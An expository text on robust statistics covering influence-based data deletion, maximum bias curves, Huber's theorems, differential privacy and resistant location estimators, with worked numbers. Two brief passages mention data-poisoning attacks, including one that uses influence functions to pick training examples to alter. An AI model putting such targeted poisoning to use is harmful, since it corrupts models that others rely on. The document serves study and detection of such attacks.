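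A result can fail this test even without outliers or a wrong model if the effect is small relative to the noise. Least squares can pass despite its unbounded influence function, because an adversary who can only delete records cannot add extreme ones. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding results that fail and suggest treating them as less likely to hold in a slightly different population.

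Researchers also use the method well outside development economics. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies it to gene-expression data, and others have applied it to leaderboards that rank language models by votes. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) say such methods approximate a maximum bias curve for the data at hand.

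### Where the straight line fails

High leverage is one reason why the prediction can be wrong. A record's leverage h, a number between 0 and 1, measures how unusual its inputs are. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give the exact effect of deleting one record from a least-squares regression, a long-established formula:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢrᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

X is the table of inputs, with one row per record. The influence score is the expression for the true effect without the division by 1 − h, where h is the record's leverage. At a leverage of 0.01 the score is 1% too small, but at 0.99 the true effect is 100 times the score.

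*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 1,000 points scattered around a line of slope −1 and one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). The fitted slope was almost +1, and deleting the distant point would have returned it to nearly −1. AMIP picked an ordinary point instead, because the outlier had pulled the line so close to itself that its residual and influence score were both nearly zero.

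Dividing by 1 − h solves the problem for one record but not for several that mask one another. If two outliers lie close together, deleting either one changes little because the other still keeps the fitted line near them. Huang and colleagues added a cluster of 10 points far to the right of 1,000 others. The slope within each group was about −1, but the slope of the whole dataset was 0.52. Deleting the cluster changed the slope to −0.99. Both AMIP and the sum of the exact one-record effects selected a mixture of ordinary points and points from the cluster, and the slope stayed positive when those were deleted.

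For a regression with one input and no intercept, the exact effect of deleting a set S shows why the individual effects do not add up:

(sum of xᵢrᵢ over S) / (sum of xᵢ² over the records that remain)

The numerator is a simple sum, but the denominator shrinks with every deletion, so each record's effect depends on which others have been deleted. The linear prediction is therefore also inaccurate for large groups, even without outliers. It keeps the original denominator and typically underestimates the effect, as it did with the mean of five numbers.

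The denominator is the curvature of the loss, and the error is largest when a deletion leaves the loss nearly flat. In another example from Huang and colleagues, 1,000 points had almost identical inputs and 10 lay to one side. Those 10 accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in the input. The slope was 7.40 with them and −1.04 without them. AMIP again missed the change, because its influence scores used the curvature calculated with the 10 points included.

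Broderick and colleagues found that the linear approximation also failed near the edge of a parameter's permitted range. In a model of all seven microcredit trials, they estimated the standard deviation between countries of the effect on positive profits. The linear approximation predicted that deleting a chosen 0.5% of records would lower the logarithm of this standard deviation from −3.10 to −4.97, but refitting the model without those records raised it to −1.60.

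These failures also occur in real data. In a gene-expression dataset of 65,539 points, deleting 172 (0.26%) reverses the association between two genes. AMIP could not reverse it even with 656 deletions. Huang and colleagues had more success with greedy deletion, which removes the most influential record, refits the model, recalculates the exact effect of deleting each remaining record, and repeats. It was the only method that passed all their tests. On 75,000 simulated records with 50 inputs, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for AMIP. But greedy deletion cannot restore a record that it removed too early, and researchers have constructed datasets on which it fails.

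### Exact answers and certificates

A successful deletion gives only an upper limit on the number of records needed, since a smaller set may exist. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) found published studies that had treated the AMIP figure as the minimum. One reported that reversing its result on incarceration in the American South would require deleting at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by deleting less than 6%. For a study of whether dictatorships overstate their economic growth, they reduced the figure from 5% to about 3%.

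A claim of robustness requires proof that no deletion up to a certain size can change the result. This is hard in general. Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, any method guaranteed to find the smallest deletion that changes the result takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their proof concerns a version of the problem that allows records to be partly deleted.

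Algorithms can still give useful bounds on how many observations must be deleted to reverse a result in many real datasets. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) presents two algorithms whose bounds are valid for any dataset, although the gap between the upper and lower bounds may be wide. In the study of dictatorships, which has 3,895 records and 209 inputs, the smallest deletion known to reverse the result removes 2.8% of the data, and the algorithms certified that deleting 0.7% or less could not reverse it. For one of the Progresa regressions, the upper and lower bounds were both 5 households. For the Medicaid outcomes, the certified lower bound was typically between a quarter and a third of the number of deletions that AMIP had found.

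*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) solves the problem exactly for a single regression coefficient. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible effect of deleting k records. It gives each record the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², where the first term is the record's pull on the coefficient and the second accounts for the curvature removed with the record. It then selects the k records with the highest scores, calculates the true effect of deleting them and uses this as the next guess. When the selected set stops changing, it is the most influential set of that size. In simulations this took three rounds on average, and finding the most influential set of 100,000 records among a million took less than 0.2 seconds.

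The algorithm showed that deleting 15 or fewer observations can reverse the sign of the estimated effect in every one of the microcredit trials. In the Mongolian trial, greedy deletion made a wrong choice early on, and its later steps did not correct it. To use the algorithm on a regression with other inputs, the analyst must first adjust for them and then hold that adjustment fixed. The algorithm also does not cover logistic regression, so it cannot be used to certify a Bradley–Terry ranking.

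Some set of observations must be the most influential in any dataset, so an influential set is not necessarily wrong. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) developed a test of whether the largest influence is greater than chance would produce. In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, deleting one bird raised the estimated relation between head and leg length from 0.011 to 0.219. The test flagged this influence as excessive, and someone had probably entered the bird's two measurements in the wrong columns. In a dataset of 32,561 incomes, deleting the most influential 1% could move the coefficient for men from 0.062 to as low as 0.021 or as high as 0.099, but the test did not flag this as excessive.

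### Neural networks

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to neural networks in 2017. Their aim was to trace a model's prediction back to the training examples behind it. Retraining without each example in turn would answer the question directly, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation. The influence function offers a shortcut. If ℓ is the loss on one example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, deleting a training example z changes the loss on a test example by approximately

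(1/n) ∇ℓ(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

This has the same form as the M-estimator formula, with the pull multiplied by the inverse of the curvature. A positive value means that removing z would make the model do worse on the test example.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers often stop training early, and the loss is nearly flat in many directions, where inverting H magnifies small errors. H is also too large to store for a big model, so researchers applying the method to large language models since 2023 have approximated it. An influence estimate for such a model can be wrong because the linear approximation or the approximation of H is inaccurate, or because retraining reaches a different minimum.

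Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that even in models as simple as logistic regression, influence functions tend to understate the effect of deleting records when the number of parameters is comparable to or larger than the number of records. Their rescaled version was significantly more accurate on a range of real datasets and needed little extra computation. They also describe simple data-poisoning attacks that ordinary influence functions miss but the rescaled version detects.

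There is only weak evidence that influence estimates predict how changing the training data affects a language model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies from 2022, 2025 and 2026 in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting examples. Influence scores are therefore better suited to choosing which examples to investigate than to replacing retraining. Attackers can also use influence functions to select existing training examples and alter them for a targeted poisoning attack, as Infusion (2026) does.

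## The largest error at a given level of corruption

The maximum bias curve gives the largest error that contamination can cause in an estimate, as a function of the contamination fraction ε. The influence function describes this error only when ε is tiny, and the breakdown point is the value of ε at which the error becomes infinite. In most contaminated datasets, ε is between these two extremes.

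### The maximum bias curve

For an estimator T and a clean distribution F₀, the curve is

b(ε) = sup |T(F) − T(F₀)|, with the supremum over all F that the contamination model allows at level ε

*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) lists the maximum-bias curve as a further measure of robustness alongside the breakdown point and the influence function, but the curve also gives information about both. Under the Huber mixture, its slope at ε = 0 is normally the gross-error sensitivity, which is the largest absolute value of the influence function, and the curve goes to infinity at the breakdown point. For the mean of a normal population, the curve is infinite at every ε above zero.

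The median's curve has a simple formula. In a standard normal population, the adversary does the most damage by placing all the bad records on one side, say above the median. Only clean records then lie below the new median b, so (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives

b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

The curve's slope at ε = 0 is 1.253, which is the median's gross-error sensitivity. At ε = 1/2 the expression in brackets reaches 1 and the curve goes to infinity.

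The table compares this curve with the straight-line prediction. It also shows the median's curve when the adversary replaces good records instead of adding bad ones, and the curve for Huber's estimator with a cut-off of 1.5 under the Huber mixture.

| ε | Median | Prediction 1.253ε | Median, records replaced | Huber's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
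| 25% | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.33 | 2.68 |

With replacement, the formula is Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), and the initial slope is twice the gross-error sensitivity.

*Short course on robust statistics* repeats a textbook rule of thumb that the straight line is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. For the median, these limits are 12.5% and 25% contamination, where the line underestimates the maximum bias by 13% and 27%. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) similarly criticizes error bounds stated in terms of ε, because ε approximates the maximum bias only when ε is small.

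Discarding outliers would not prevent this error, because bad records just above the median move it as far as extreme ones do. If the 10% of bad records all lie far to one side, the median's bias of 0.14 also exceeds its standard error from random sampling once the sample has more than about 100 records.

The median and Huber's estimator both have a breakdown point of 1/2, yet their maximum biases differ by more than a third at 10% contamination. The gap can be much wider for data in d dimensions. As *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) notes, the coordinate-wise median also has a breakdown point of 1/2, but its maximum bias is of order ε√d, while the best possible is of order ε.

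### Why the median has the smallest maximum bias

Huber proved in 1964 that no translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median when the clean distribution is symmetric with a single peak. The proof for the standard normal follows, where φ is the density and b is the median's maximum bias at the given ε.

1. Construct a distribution F₊ with density (1 − ε)φ(x) below b, and make the part above b a mirror image of the part below. The lower half has probability (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, so the total is 1.
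2. Above b, the mirrored density is higher than (1 − ε)φ(x). F₊ is therefore a Huber mixture, consisting of a share 1 − ε of clean normal data and a share ε of bad records above b.
3. Reflect F₊ around zero to get F₋, which is a Huber mixture for the same reason. F₋ is also an exact copy of F₊ moved down by 2b.
4. An equivariant estimator must give answers 2b apart on the two distributions. The true centre is 0 in both cases, so at least one answer is wrong by b or more.

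At 10% contamination, F₊ looks almost like a normal distribution centred on 0.14. It has two peaks, but the dip between them is only about 1% deep. About 98% of the bad records lie between 0.14 and 3, among the good values.

The result concerns only bias. The median is less precise than the mean on clean normal data, so an analyst with a small sample and few bad records may do better with another estimator.

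### A limit on every estimator

Huber's theorem applies only to equivariant estimators, which excludes, for example, an estimator that always returns zero. A more general argument covers every estimator. Suppose two clean distributions, P₁ and P₂, have densities p₁ and p₂ and are a total variation distance δ apart.

1. At each point, take the larger of p₁ and p₂. The area under the resulting curve is 1 + δ.
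2. Multiply the curve by 1 − ε. If δ is at most ε/(1 − ε), the area is now no more than 1. Add probability anywhere to bring it up to exactly 1, and call the result F.
3. F is at least (1 − ε)p₁ everywhere, so it is a possible contaminated version of P₁. It is also a possible contaminated version of P₂.
4. Data from F look the same whichever distribution was the clean one, so an estimator's answers do too. If the two true values are D apart, no answer can be closer than D/2 to both. In at least one of the two cases, the estimator therefore misses by D/2 or more with probability at least one half.

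For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres D apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(D/2) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives D/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), which is the same curve as the median's. In a large sample from a normal population with an unknown centre, no estimator can guarantee a smaller error than the median.

This argument does not depend on the sample size. For any ε above zero, two different normal distributions can be close enough to produce the same contaminated data, so some error remains however much data is collected. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that the worst-case error of any estimator is at least of the order of the best achievable error on clean data or the largest gap between distributions that contamination can make indistinguishable, whichever is larger. For the mean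 of a normal population, the clean-data error shrinks like 1/√n and the gap is proportional to ε. Contamination therefore makes little difference until the number of bad records reaches the order of √n, or around 100 in a sample of 10,000.

Preference data have the same limit. Suppose response A wins 54% of its comparisons with response B, and 10% of the records may be bad. Under the Huber mixture, A's true share could be as low as (54 − 10)/0.9 = 48.9% or as high as 54/0.9 = 60%. If the adversary can replace good records, the range is 44% to 64%. Both ranges include 50%, so collecting more comparisons with the same contamination and the same observed share would not establish which response people prefer. A's observed share would have to exceed 55% under the mixture, or 60% under replacement, to show that people prefer A.

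*A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) analysed a simple test that can tell two clean distributions, P₁ and P₂, apart whenever the total variation distance between them exceeds 2ε. The analyst finds the set of values that are more likely under P₁ than under P₂, then checks which distribution better predicts the share of records in that set. For example, to decide whether a normal distribution is centred on 0 or 1, the analyst counts the records below 0.5. Clean data would put 69% of them there if the centre is 0 and 31% if it is 1. With 10% contamination, about 360 records are enough to keep the sum of the two error probabilities below 1%.

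This test does not require the analyst to know ε. Huber's test has the smallest possible error, but it limits the weight of each record by an amount that depends on ε. When the contamination is arbitrary, the analyst cannot determine ε from the data, because bad records may look exactly like good ones. Using the maximum bias curve also requires an assumption about ε from outside the data.

### What happens near one half

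At ε = 1/2, the limit ε/(1 − ε) reaches 1, the largest possible total variation distance between two distributions, so any pair can produce the same data. If half the records centre on 0 and half on 1,000, either group could be the genuine one. The gap between the groups could be any size, so the possible error is unlimited.

Earlier results on the smallest achievable error mostly assumed that ε stayed a fixed distance below one half. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, removed this restriction for normal data. Their adversary sees all N clean records, knows the true mean and the estimator, and replaces a share ε of the records. In d dimensions with standard deviation σ, the smallest worst-case squared error is, up to constant factors, the larger of

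σ²d / (N(1 − 2ε)) and σ²ε² log(e / (1 − 2ε))

The first quantity is the error from a clean sample of N(1 − 2ε) records. Each bad record reduces the effective sample size by two, because the adversary can use it to cancel the evidence of a good one. With 10,000 records, replacing 4,900 leaves the equivalent of 200 clean records, and replacing 4,990 leaves 20.

The second quantity is the part of the error that more data cannot remove. It grows without limit as the level of corruption approaches one half, but very slowly. In one dimension, the median's maximum bias under replacement is 2.33 at 49%, 3.09 at 49.9% and 3.72 at 49.99%. The growth is slow because normal distributions have thin tails, so two of them barely overlap unless their centres are fairly close. For a standard Cauchy population, which has very long tails, the same calculation gives 31.8 at 49% and 3,183 at 49.99%. Peng and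 Neykov leave extending their result to heavier tails for future work.

Extra knowledge can reduce these errors. If the analyst knows that the mean lies in a certain region, the error need never exceed the region's width, even when the corrupted fraction is close to one half. Peng and Neykov also cite a result showing that the achievable error can be substantially smaller than under arbitrary contamination when the bad records are themselves normal and differ only in their means.

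### When most of the data are corrupt

If the clean share α is below one half, list-decodable estimation can still produce a short list of candidates that includes one close to the truth. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives crowdsourcing as an application, since most respondents may be unreliable or malicious. Another application is data with several genuine clusters. If there are k clusters of equal size, any of them could be the clean data with α = 1/k, so the list must contain a candidate near each one.

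*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) outlines a short proof that the list need not be long. Suppose the clean data are normal with a known spread. A candidate mean is consistent with the data if a normal distribution centred on it, scaled down to a share α, fits underneath the observed distribution. The analyst keeps adding consistent candidates that are far from everything already on the list, and stops when none remain. The true mean is always consistent, so it must then be close to something on the list.

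We can bound the length of the list by assigning every point in space to its nearest candidate. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each candidate's normal distribution lies in its own region. Each region then contains at least α/2 of the observed data. The regions do not overlap, so there are at most 2/α candidates, or eight when a quarter of the data is clean.

"Far enough apart" here means a distance of order √log(1/α), and the best candidate's error is of the same order. Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant published the first efficient algorithm in 2017. Its error was larger, about 1/√α, but it assumed only that the clean data had limited variance. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) reports that this algorithm's list also had a length of order 1/α.

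A longer list can be more accurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues proved that to get one candidate within a distance r of the truth, for small r, the list must have a length of about

exp(C log²(1/α) / r²)

for some constant C, and that this length is sufficient in any number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore raises the length to the fourth power, so a list of 10 becomes a list of 10,000. Their algorithm can in principle reach an error of 0.01 in a time that grows only polynomially with the dimension. With α = 1/4, however, log²(1/α)/r² is then about 19,000, and the list would be far too long to use unless C were tiny.

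A few trusted records are enough to identify the right candidate, which the corrupted data alone cannot do. The number needed is proportional to log(L)/r², where L is the length of the list, and does not depend on the dimension. Estimating the mean from trusted records alone would take more records as the dimension grows.

### How many records it takes in a given dataset

The maximum bias curve describes a population, but an analyst usually has one dataset and wants to know how many corrupted records it would take to distort the estimate. Ke and Avella Medina define two measures for an adversary who can replace records with arbitrary values. The threshold breakdown point is the smallest share of the n records the adversary must replace to move the estimate by at least η. The m-sensitivity is the largest shift the adversary can cause by replacing m records. As η goes to infinity, the threshold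 breakdown point becomes the ordinary finite-sample breakdown point.

For M-estimators of location with a convex loss, both measures have exact formulas. The best way to push the estimate up is to remove the m lowest values and put the replacements infinitely high. If θ is the original estimate and x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ are the sorted values, m replacements can raise the estimate by η exactly when

Σ ψ(x₍ᵢ₎ − θ − η) + mψ(∞) ≥ 0, summing over i > m

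The sum is the pull of the remaining good records on an estimate of θ + η, and mψ(∞) is the largest possible pull from the bad records. A mirror-image condition covers downward shifts. The threshold breakdown point is the smallest m/n that meets either condition.

For the earlier values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, Huber's estimator with a cut-off of 1.5 gives an estimate of 4. If the adversary replaces the 2 and the 3 with very large values, the good records left are 4, 5 and 6. At an estimate of 6.25, their pulls are −1.5, −1.25 and −0.25, which add up to −3. The two bad records pull with 2 × 1.5 = 3, which cancels this. The estimate therefore moves from 4 to 6.25, and the 2-sensitivity is 2.25. The same calculation gives a 1-sensitivity of 1, and with three replacements the shift is unlimited.

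The threshold breakdown point is therefore 1/5 for shifts up to 1, 2/5 for shifts up to 2.25 and 3/5 for larger shifts. The median has the same 1-sensitivity, but its 2-sensitivity is only 2. The ordinary breakdown point is 3/5 for both estimators, so it does not reflect this difference.

As the sample grows with m/n held near ε, the m-sensitivity approaches the maximum bias curve under replacement. For the median of a normal population, the table above lists this limit in its fourth column. Ke and Avella Medina also provide a bootstrap method that puts a confidence interval around either measure by repeatedly reweighting the records at random.

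They applied the method to a trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure, in which 10 men took calcium and 11 took a placebo. A robust test found no significant effect. Replacing one record could make the result significant at the 5% level, even though the estimates break down only when about half of a group is corrupt. At the 0.1% level, replacing one record could not change the conclusion.

The exact formula assumes that the analyst knows the spread of the data. If the analyst must estimate the spread too, the adversary can distort that estimate, and the method gives only upper and lower bounds on the largest error. The formulas cover only a single location or scale parameter and have not yet been extended to regression.

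The 2015 paper on covariance matrices uses a population version of the threshold, partly to cover quantities with a limited range. This version, the δ-breakdown point, is the smallest contamination level ε that has a non-negligible chance of moving the estimate by more than δ.

### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing one person's record alters the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^λ, where a smaller λ means stronger privacy. The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the largest change one record can cause in the result. For the mean of unbounded data, no finite amount of noise is enough.

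In the sample 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, changing one record can move the median by only 1. In the sample 2, 3, 4, 1,000 and 1,001, replacing the 2 with a number above 1,000 moves the median from 4 to 1,000. If the analyst therefore adds a little noise to the first sample and more to the second, the amount of noise reveals something about the data.

Counting records solves this problem. For each possible answer t, let m(t) be the number of records that would have to change for the estimate to become t. The analyst then picks an answer at random from a limited range, with probability proportional to exp(−λm(t)/2). Changing one person's record changes m(t) by at most 1, so it changes this expression by a factor of at most e^(λ/2). The normalizing total changes by at most the same factor, so the probability of each answer changes by a factor of at most e^λ.

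The count m(t) is essentially the threshold breakdown point multiplied by n. If the estimator is the median of 1,000 closely spaced values, about 500 of them must change to produce a distant answer. With λ = 1, such an answer has a relative weight of about e^(−250), so the private answer almost always stays close to the actual median. If the estimator is the mean, changing one value can produce any answer, so the private result is nearly useless. Ke and Avella Medina trace the connection between robust statistics and differential privacy to Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei in 2009, and note that several later private methods have used such counts.

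Differential privacy also gives some protection against corruption. If an adversary changes m records, the probability of any output changes by at most a factor of e^(λm), where λ is the privacy parameter. With λ = 0.01, ten bad records can raise that probability by at most about 11%. Because the bound depends on the number of records changed, it becomes very weak when an adversary controls 1% of a large dataset. For a dataset of a million records, that is 10,000 records and a factor of e^100.

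## Resistant estimators for a single quantity and what they cost

The median has the smallest maximum bias, but its efficiency on clean normal data is 2/π, or 64%, so it needs 57% more records than the mean for the same precision. Other estimators lose less precision and still limit the damage from bad records. M-estimators do this through the choice of ψ, which determines the shape of the influence function.

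### The Huber estimator

Huber's estimator combines the squared loss of the mean with the absolute loss of the median. If u is a record's distance from the estimate in standard deviations, the loss is

ρ(u) = u²/2 for |u| ≤ k, and k|u| − k²/2 for |u| > k

A record's pull on the estimate is the derivative of the loss, ψ(u) = max(−k, min(k, u)). It grows in proportion to the record's distance from the estimate up to the clipping point k and then stays constant, so a record 100 standard deviations away has no more pull than one at k. A very large k gives the mean, and a k close to zero gives the median.

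On normal data, the asymptotic variance of the estimate is

G(k) = [1 − 2kφ(k) + 2(k² − 1)Φ(−k)] / [1 − 2Φ(−k)]²

*Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026) uses this formula to plan experiments. Its numerator is the average of ψ², and its denominator is the square of the share of records within k. The efficiency, 1/G(k), is 90% at k = 1, 95% at k = 1.345 and 99% at k = 2. Huber recalled that Tukey thought all efficiencies between 90% and 100% were nearly the same to a user. The breakdown point is 1/2 for any k, as long as bad records cannot distort the standard deviation used to measure u.

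### Huber's minimax theorem

In 1964 Huber linked k to the contamination fraction ε by looking for the M-estimator with the smallest worst-case variance over all mixtures (1 − ε)Φ + εH with H symmetric. The proof, which Loh outlines in a more general form, is as follows.

1. An M-estimator's variance is E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])². With Huber's ψ, bad records do the most harm beyond k, where ψ² takes its largest value, k², and ψ′ is zero. It does not matter how far beyond k they lie.
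2. Consider the density f₀ that equals (1 − ε)φ(x) up to k on either side and (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) further out. The exponential tails lie above the normal ones, so f₀ is a Huber mixture with all its bad records beyond k. Huber's estimator therefore has its worst-case variance at f₀.
3. The total probability under f₀ must be 1, which gives the equation linking k to ε: 2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).
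4. The derivative of −log f₀ is exactly Huber's ψ, so Huber's estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimator for f₀. No other M-estimator has a smaller variance at f₀, and so none has a smaller worst case.

Statisticians call f₀ the least favourable distribution. Huber was surprised that its tails were only exponential, as he had expected much heavier ones. The table gives the solution for four levels of contamination.

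| ε | k | Largest variance | Efficiency on clean normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.07 | 99% |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 96% |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.49 | 92% |
| 20% | 0.86 | 2.05 | 88% |

At 10% contamination, the median's largest variance is 1.94 and the mean's is infinite.

The theorem assumes that bad records fall evenly on both sides, which is its weak point. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, called exact symmetry "repugnant" to the spirit of robustness. He had needed it because one-sided contamination causes a bias that more data do not reduce, which would have made the median the best choice in large samples. He argued that random error usually matters more than this bias at practical sample sizes and contamination rates. Whether it does depends on the sample size and contamination rate. If 5% of records lie far to one side, Huber's estimator with k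 = 1.5 has a smaller mean squared error than the median up to about 120 records. At 1% contamination, the limit is about 3,600.

Later work dropped the assumption that contamination is symmetric. Jaeckel, in *Robust Estimates of Location*, proved a similar theorem for mean squared error, with an asymmetry that shrinks as the sample grows. Huber's finite-sample theory allows any contamination and minimises the chance that the estimate misses by more than a chosen distance *a* on either side. The solution again has a clipped ψ, with a *k* that depends on ε and *a* but not on the sample size. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, minimised combinations of variance and bias.

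### Hampel's problem

Hampel asked which estimator has the smallest variance on clean data if no record's influence may exceed a cap c. This means minimising E[IF²] subject to |IF(x)| ≤ c for every x. The answer depends on the score s(x), the derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter. For the centre of a standard normal population, s(x) = x.

An estimator that gives the right answer on clean data has an influence function with E[IF] = 0 and E[IF × s] = 1, where s is the score. Because E[IF × s] is fixed, minimising E[IF²] is the same as minimising E[(IF − λs)²] for any constant λ. Without a cap on the influence, the solution is IF = λs. If the influence must stay between −c and c, the best value at each x is the permitted value closest to λs(x), which is λs(x) clipped to that range. For a skewed population, the analyst must also subtract a constant from the score to keep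 the average influence at zero.

For normal data, the solution is again Huber's estimator. Its gross-error sensitivity is 1.64 at k = 1.345, and the lowest possible is 1.25, which the median attains. Hampel's method also covers parameters for which there is no counterpart to Huber's theorem. Rousseeuw, in *Estimation and Testing by Means of Optimally Robust Statistics*, extended the method to estimators built from sorted values or ranks. Huber considered such optimality results heuristic at best, because they concern only infinitesimal contamination.

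### Trimmed means

With m of the n sorted values dropped from each end, the trimmed mean is

T = (x₍ₘ₊₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋ₘ₎) / (n − 2m)

Its breakdown point is α = m/n. Its efficiency on normal data is 97% for 5% trimming, 94% for 10% and 84% for 25%.

An extreme record still has some influence on a trimmed mean, because it takes a place at the end of the sorted sample and so keeps in the average a genuine value that would otherwise have been dropped. The influence function therefore levels off instead of falling to zero, and it matches that of a Huber estimator with k = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). Tukey had expected this behaviour from Winsorizing, which replaces each extreme value with the nearest value that is kept, but Huber noted that trimming produces it instead.

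A 10% trimmed mean and a Huber estimator with k = 1.28 respond identically to a tiny amount of contamination and have the same efficiency, but their breakdown points are 10% and 50%, respectively.

Trimming also works when the analyst knows only that the variance is finite. *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences* (2023) describes a version by Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson that splits the sample in two. The analyst uses one part to set lower and upper limits, then clips the values in the other part at these limits and averages them.

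### Redescending estimators

Huber's estimator limits the pull of a distant record, while a redescending estimator removes it. The best-known example is Tukey's biweight:

ψ(u) = u(1 − (u/c)²)² for |u| ≤ c, and 0 for |u| > c

The corresponding loss is (c²/6)[1 − (1 − (u/c)²)³] for |u| ≤ c and c²/6 beyond that. With c = 4.685, the estimator is 95% efficient on normal data, and its breakdown point is about 47% if the scale is known.

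If 10% of the records lie far to one side, they shift Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 by 0.18 standard deviations and do not shift the biweight. If they lie about two standard deviations out, where a record influences the biweight most, they shift the biweight by 0.20 and Huber's estimator by 0.18 again. Redescending estimators such as the biweight therefore protect better than Huber's against obvious errors, but not against errors that resemble good data.

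The variance can also increase where the pull is falling, because records there reduce the average slope of ψ, which is in the denominator of the variance formula. The biweight's slope reaches −0.8 at a distance of 3.6. If 10% of the records lie at that distance, half on each side, the biweight's variance is 1.59, compared with 1.50 for Huber's estimator. If the same records lie much further out, the biweight's variance is 1.17 and Huber's is still 1.50. Huber criticised the biweight for falling too steeply and preferred Hampel's earlier designs, in which the pull rises, stays level and then declines more gently. He conceded that the flaw might be negligible to a user.

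### Median of means

In a skewed population, such as incomes, the estimators above can miss the mean even when every record is correct. Median of means is better suited to this problem. The analyst divides the n records into k blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the averages:

T = median(x̄₁, x̄₂, …, x̄ₖ)

If the population has standard deviation σ, each block average lies within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of these averages can miss by more than this only if at least half of them do, and the probability of that is at most e^(−k/8). With 111 blocks, the chance that the error exceeds about 21σ/√n is therefore less than one in a million. For the ordinary mean, finite variance alone guarantees only a bound of 1,000σ/√n at the same confidence level. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) points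 out that the analyst must choose the confidence level first, because it determines the number of blocks.

One bad record can ruin the mean of its block. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) gives a breakdown point of at least k/(2n) for n records in k blocks, so 111 blocks of 100 records each tolerate about 0.5% contamination. When a share η of the records may be corrupt, the proof in *Uniform mean estimation via generic chaining* (2025) uses at least 10ηn blocks, so at least nine-tenths of the blocks are clean.

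de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, proved that the method's error is of the best possible order when the analyst knows only that the variance is finite. It is not optimal for light-tailed populations. For example, suppose an adversary replaces 1% of 10,000 normal records, and the analyst uses 1,000 blocks of ten. The adversary can spoil 100 blocks and move the median of means by about 0.08 standard deviations. The same 100 replacements move the ordinary median by only 0.025.

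Median of means also has the median's low efficiency. According to *Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020), its asymptotic variance is πσ²/2, which is 57% more than the mean's. *Efficient median of means estimator* (2023) shows that taking the median over many overlapping blocks can reduce the variance to σ².

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency on normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 100% |
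| Median | 50% | 64% |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 50% | 95% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 10% | 94% |
| 25% trimmed mean | 25% | 84% |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | about 47% | 95% |
| Median of means, k blocks | at least k/(2n) | 64% with many blocks |

### A worked sample

In the sample 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 30 and 40, the last two values are errors. The eight good values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.

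The mean of all ten is 15, and the median is 10.5. The 10% trimmed mean drops the 7 and the 40 and gives 12.9. It keeps the 30 because 20% of the data are bad and all the bad values are on the same side.

Huber's estimator needs a measure of scale. The median absolute deviation is 2, and multiplying it by 1.483 gives 2.97, which is comparable to a standard deviation on normal data. With k = 1.345, the clipping distance is 1.345 × 2.97, or about 4. The calculation starts at the median. At each step, the analyst moves any value more than 4 from the current estimate to a distance of exactly 4, then averages the ten values to get the next estimate.

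| Step | Current estimate | Value used for both 30 and 40 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 10.98 |
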